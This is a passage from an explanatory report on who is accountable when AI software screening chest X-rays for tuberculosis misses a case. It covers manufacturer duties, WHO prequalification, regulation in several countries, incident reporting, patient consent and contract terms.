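Several rows can apply at once. She may also have caught TB after the X-ray, in which case the reading was right.

### What each of them owed her

The manufacturer is responsible for providing honest figures and clear warnings. Under WHO's draft specification for TB software, the instructions must give the measured performance, the conditions in which the software may do worse, and any safety information that staff should pass on to patients. If the company knew that its software often missed disease in one part of the lung and did not disclose this, citing an average sensitivity of 90% would not adequately defend it.

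The central service controlled the software version that read her X-ray, and it alone could see results from all 20 clinics. It owed her a working system and a record of what that system did. Nguyen and colleagues call for audit trails that cover both the software's output and what staff did next. Without that record, nobody can tell whether her score of 0.26 came from the current version or an old one. If a fault caused the low score, the service has to find everyone else it affected.

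Choosing the threshold is a decision about the whole programme, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, so a nurse at the clinic can't answer for it. According to Min, the project team in Tondo made that decision, partly because of operational constraints. Setting a threshold rations tests, so whoever chose 0.30 owed the woman a recorded reason for it and an estimate of how many cases it would miss. A funder that pays for software but not for enough sputum tests shares the responsibility, even if a ministry official chose the threshold.

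Even without a radiologist, the clinic should have asked about her symptoms, followed the rules on whom to test, and told her when to come back. The operator was responsible for taking a usable image and filing it under the right name. An operator with a few days' training can't judge whether 0.26 was a reasonable score, and shouldn't be blamed for it. Under WHO's draft, manufacturers must show that their training prepares the intended users for the tasks involved in using the software.

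WHO accepts no liability. Its 2025 policy statement on the software carries a general notice that responsibility for interpreting and using the material "lies with the reader". A ministry can cite WHO's approval as a good reason for choosing a product, but it can't pass the woman's complaint on to WHO.

### Assisting a reader or replacing one

Software that assists a reader marks areas of the X-ray for a radiologist, who examines the image and signs the report. Software that replaces a reader produces a result that the clinic acts on without a radiologist. The same program can do either job. Regulators assess a device for its intended use, the purpose the manufacturer states in the instructions.

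The investigator should therefore read that statement early. If the manufacturer sold the software only to assist radiologists, and the service let it clear the woman without one, the service has taken on much of the responsibility for the result. If the manufacturer sold it for use without a human reader, the manufacturer has to defend the software's performance in that role.

Many programmes mix the two. When a radiologist reviews only the flagged X-rays, the software assists with those and replaces the radiologist for the rest. A ministry might truthfully say that a doctor oversees the system, but that oversight would not have helped the woman, because no doctor saw her X-ray.

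### WHO's specification is still a draft

WHO assesses TB software in two separate ways. In June 2025, it approved six products based on how accurately they read X-rays. Prequalification also examines the company behind the product, including how it controls updates, handles complaints and corrects faults. WHO checks compliance in later audits and can remove a product from its list.

The draft specification for prequalification covers only software that replaces the radiologist's decision, not the radiographer's work. It excludes software that only assists a reader. Prequalification would not show that the software improves patients' care, because WHO leaves studies of that effect to health ministries and programme managers.

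Progress has been slow. WHO's *Request for Proposals* (2022) sought a contractor to write the specification, and the draft dates from February 2024. WHO's *Call for Experts* (2026) was still seeking people to review manufacturers' files in April 2026. The 2026 pilot is open only to products that WHO's policy process has already endorsed, according to WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices*. On 25 September 2026, WHO (2026) announced that it was widening prequalification to include TB screening technologies. By early December, it did not appear to have published a final specification or prequalified any TB software.

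WHO is stricter about laboratory tests than about CAD software. After 31 December 2026, UN agencies can keep buying TB tests that WHO endorsed earlier only if the tests also have prequalification, according to WHO's notice to manufacturers. The pilot's eligibility page sets no such deadline for CAD software. A new sputum test that could have found the woman's TB may therefore face a higher barrier than the software whose result indicated she didn't need one.

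For now, large buyers do some of the checking. The Global Fund's *List of eligible X-rays systems and CAD/AI software for TB Screening* (2025) names products that meet the fund's quality requirements. The Stop TB Partnership's Global Drug Facility, which buys TB supplies for many countries, began selecting software suppliers in July 2026. It will invite bids only from suppliers that meet its quality and technical requirements, according to i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026).

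These checks don't protect patients when a programme gets its software without buying it, since donated software may never go through a buyer's quality check. Erwin John Carpio, the Philippine radiologist, told Michigan Public that companies usually offer the technology to developing countries for free.

### What the law requires in different places

The European Union sorts medical devices by risk, from class I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to class III. Manufacturers can certify most class I devices themselves, while higher classes need an outside inspection body. The twelve products in the comparison with eleven radiologists all did the same job, but three were in class IIb, two in IIa and one in class I, and six had no CE mark. Some of these classes may have changed since, because the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher.

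Under that regulation, the software's class depends on how much harm a wrong decision could do. One argument for a middle class is that TB software only guides the next step and never makes the diagnosis. This is true for people the software flags, who then have a sputum test. The woman it cleared had no further test, so the low score was effectively her diagnosis.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, including record-keeping and human oversight. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Class I software would generally be exempt, because the duties apply to devices that need an outside inspection.

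In the United States, regulators have mostly considered products that assist a reader. AuntMinnie's *FDA clears Qure.ai's tuberculosis software* describes qSpot-TB as a "second-read" device. The article reports only that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave it a breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but doesn't permit sales, although the headline says it was cleared. Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, reports a clearance for software that helps detect and locate several chest abnormalities but isn't a TB product.

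Some of the rules on testing and instructions in WHO's draft come from the US regulation on medical image analysers, which defines these products as devices not intended to replace a radiologist's review. A ministry that sees "FDA-cleared" in a brochure should therefore ask what the FDA cleared the product to do.

China's regulator has approved TB X-ray software in class III, the highest of its three device classes. Approved software doesn't necessarily work alone. In the trial under way in Yichang, a doctor reads each X-ray and makes the final decision.

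India's drug regulator had cleared the qXR software for sale by September 2023, but the national TB division was still waiting for a technology assessment before recommending it, according to Science Chronicle's *Chest X-ray interpretation using AI can detect more TB cases*. States could buy the software anyway, and 24 were using it at about 150 sites. A state that did so would have to answer for choosing it.

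She has less recourse in the Philippines. Carpio says that "in our country, we don't have the laws in place yet" for cases where AI misses a TB diagnosis. He helped the national college of radiologists draft guidelines on AI. Such guidelines can improve how radiologists work, but they may have little effect in a clinic that has no radiologist, and a professional college can't force a foreign manufacturer to investigate a complaint.

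A country without a strong regulator can rely on another country's decisions. In July 2026 WHO published its first interim list of device regulators to support this, according to DevelopmentAid's *WHO releases first interim list of regulatory authorities for medical devices* (2026). Reliance spares a small agency a technical review it may not have the staff to do. But a foreign approval covers only the use the foreign regulator considered, and a local authority still has to handle complaints.

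Regulators can also permit uses that WHO's recommendation doesn't cover. In *AI tool regulatory cleared for early detection of TB in children* (2025), Qure.ai announced a European class IIb certificate for using qXR on children aged 0 to 3, who are outside WHO's recommendation. According to Unitaid and CHAI, the price agreements with DeepTek and Delft allow use in any age group for which a product gains regulatory approval. A programme that screens toddlers may be acting legally, but it can't cite WHO's recommendation if the software misses a sick child.

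### Reporting what went wrong

European law gives a manufacturer at most 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if the patient died. US law generally gives it 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have contributed to. These deadlines start only when the company learns of the case. When software misses a case of tuberculosis, the doctor who later diagnoses the patient first has to find out that software cleared the X-ray, and then tell someone.

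WHO's draft partly covers countries with no reporting law by requiring manufacturers to have a way to handle feedback from every country where they sell. Manufacturers must also give WHO a list of incidents and corrective actions, with the causes. A manufacturer that has had no incidents must state this on its letterhead.

It is hard to decide what counts as an incident. If the manufacturer promised 90% sensitivity, it can argue that the woman was one of the 100 expected misses and that nothing malfunctioned. A regulator could overlook serious faults if it received all 100 reports, but it needs some of them to see a pattern. A reasonable rule is for clinics to tell the central service about every missed case they learn of. The service would then report a case to the manufacturer and the regulator if an expert can see the disease on the old image, a technical fault contributed, or there have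 been several similar cases.

Incident rates can also be misleadingly low. In its draft, WHO suggests dividing the number of incidents by the number of units sold. A service with 20 licences and no reported incidents would have a rate of zero, even if its software had missed tuberculosis in 100 people. WHO also allows a rate per use, which suits software better but still leaves out unreported cases.

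Clinics also need to know if a regulator in another country learns that a version of the software misses cases. Prat (2026), in *World Health Organization Update*, says that WHO is working towards a global database of manufacturers' safety notices. Many regulators publish these notices as PDFs, which are hard to collect automatically. Until the database exists, a central service should require its supplier to send it the notices directly.

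### When the image crosses a border

The woman's clinic may be in one country, the server in a second and the manufacturer in a third. A DICOM file can contain her name and date of birth as well as the X-ray image. The service should replace these personal details with a code before upload and keep the key in her country, so that the clinic can match the result to her.

Under WHO's draft, manufacturers should take account of European and US privacy law in their risk assessments and consider unauthorised physical access to the system. European data-protection law generally applies to a company that processes images in the EU, even if the patients live elsewhere. That law could help the woman if someone leaked her X-ray, but it offers little help with a missed diagnosis.

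Liability is harder to pursue across borders. The EU's revised directive on defective products covers software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. A patient outside the EU may not be able to use it, and few people recovering from advanced TB can afford a lawsuit abroad. The fairest arrangement is for one organisation in the patient's country, either the ministry or the central service, to answer the complaint and pay any compensation. It can then recover the money from the manufacturer if the software was at fault.

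International rules on reading images remotely are at an early stage. According to Prat, a resolution on fairer access to diagnostic imaging through teleradiology was due to go before the World Health Assembly in May 2026. Such a resolution can encourage governments to act, but it would not give an individual patient a legal claim.

### Who signs the report, and what the patient hears

A radiologist's signature means that a qualified person has examined the image and that the patient has someone to question. When software reads the image alone, nobody can honestly provide such a signature. Asking nurses to countersign each score would make things worse, because they would appear responsible for readings they can't check.

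A named doctor could instead sign for the procedure, confirming that the product, the threshold and the rules for testing are suitable. The result slip would include that doctor's name and a note that software read the X-ray, with the version and date. The woman would then know whom to ask, and the doctor would not be claiming to have read her X-ray.

Before the X-ray, staff should tell the patient that a computer program will read it and that a doctor may never look at it. They should also say plainly that a clear result can be wrong, for example: "This check misses about one in ten people who have TB." She should be able to refuse, and to ask what other tests the clinic can offer. If the supplier wants to use her image to train new software, it needs her separate permission, and refusing must not affect her care.

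People also need help to understand a positive result. Michigan Public reported that the mother with a cough in Mali learned within seconds that she was "positive for TB", although her sputum had not yet gone to the laboratory. The journalist mistook the software's flag for a diagnosis, and a frightened patient could do the same. In interviews in Tondo, Carnimeo and colleagues found that local people had mixed views on how reliable such "high-tech" tools were, so staff can't assume that everyone will trust the result or doubt it.

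A patient who agrees to an X-ray doesn't become responsible for the software's mistakes. Patients can accept that any test misses some cases without also agreeing to a bad software update or a threshold that nobody can justify.

### Is some reading better than none?

Peter Sands of the Global Fund argues that where radiologists are scarce, a reading by software is better than nothing. In the invented service, the software flags 900 of the 1,000 people with TB each year. If the ministry switched it off until every legal question was settled, many of those 900 would go undiagnosed for longer, and the woman would have been no better off.

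This is a strong case for using the software. Sands also cites data showing that the world has become much better at finding people with TB since WHO endorsed the technology in 2021. That evidence is weaker, because health services were also recovering from COVID-19 in those years.

However, the same money might otherwise pay for sputum tests for everyone with a cough, or for a distant radiologist, so the alternative is not always an unread X-ray. A wrong result can also do harm that an unread X-ray doesn't. If the woman began to cough a month after the screening, she may have stayed at home because the clinic had told her that her lungs were clear.

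Carpio worries that patients in poorer countries get the technology without the protections that many richer countries already have. A patient in the United States would normally have a radiologist as well as the software, and a regulator to complain to, while the woman had only the software. Nobody read her image because her country has too few radiologists, but that shortage doesn't justify failing to investigate the mistake.

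Patients can be equally protected without identical procedures everywhere. A rule that a radiologist must sign every report would end screening in the refugee camps in Chad that Sands describes. Keeping records, explaining the limits of the test and investigating missed cases are possible almost anywhere and fairly cheap. Under the new price agreements, a licence costs about $2,500 a year for each X-ray machine, or 25 cents per person at a clinic that X-rays 10,000 people a year. Spending the same amount on safeguards would bring the total to 50 cents per person, compared with about $13 for a single Xpert test.

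### What the contract should settle

Where the law is weak, the contract between the ministry, the central service and the supplier may be the only document that says who must do what. The annual fee in the new agreements covers the software, installation, training, updates and maintenance, according to Unitaid and CHAI's announcement. The announcement doesn't mention investigating missed cases or compensating patients, so a buyer should settle those points separately. A contract for a central service should cover at least the following:

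- The supplier confirms in writing that its software is meant to read X-rays without a human reader, and for which ages and kinds of patient.
- One organisation in the patient's own country handles complaints and pays compensation, whoever turns out to be at fault.
- The contract names who sets the threshold, who may change it, and where they publish the reasons.
- No new version goes live until the service has tested it, and the service can return to the old one if the test goes badly.
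- The service keeps every image and score for several years, with the version and threshold in use, and an outside investigator can see them without the supplier's permission.
- The parties agree on what counts as an incident, how quickly each must report it, and who pays to rerun old images and call patients back.
- The supplier says where it stores the images and who can open them, and doesn't train software on them without separate permission.
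- The supplier carries insurance and can't use small print to shift the cost of its own errors to the clinic.
- The supplier gives plenty of notice before a licence ends and hands over the records in a usable format.

The last point is already urgent because many programmes hold licences that have expired or soon will, and Unitaid and CHAI report that many can't afford to renew them from their own countries' budgets. If the woman's programme had lost its licence during those seven months, the investigator might have found her score, the software version that produced it and the supplier's server all gone.
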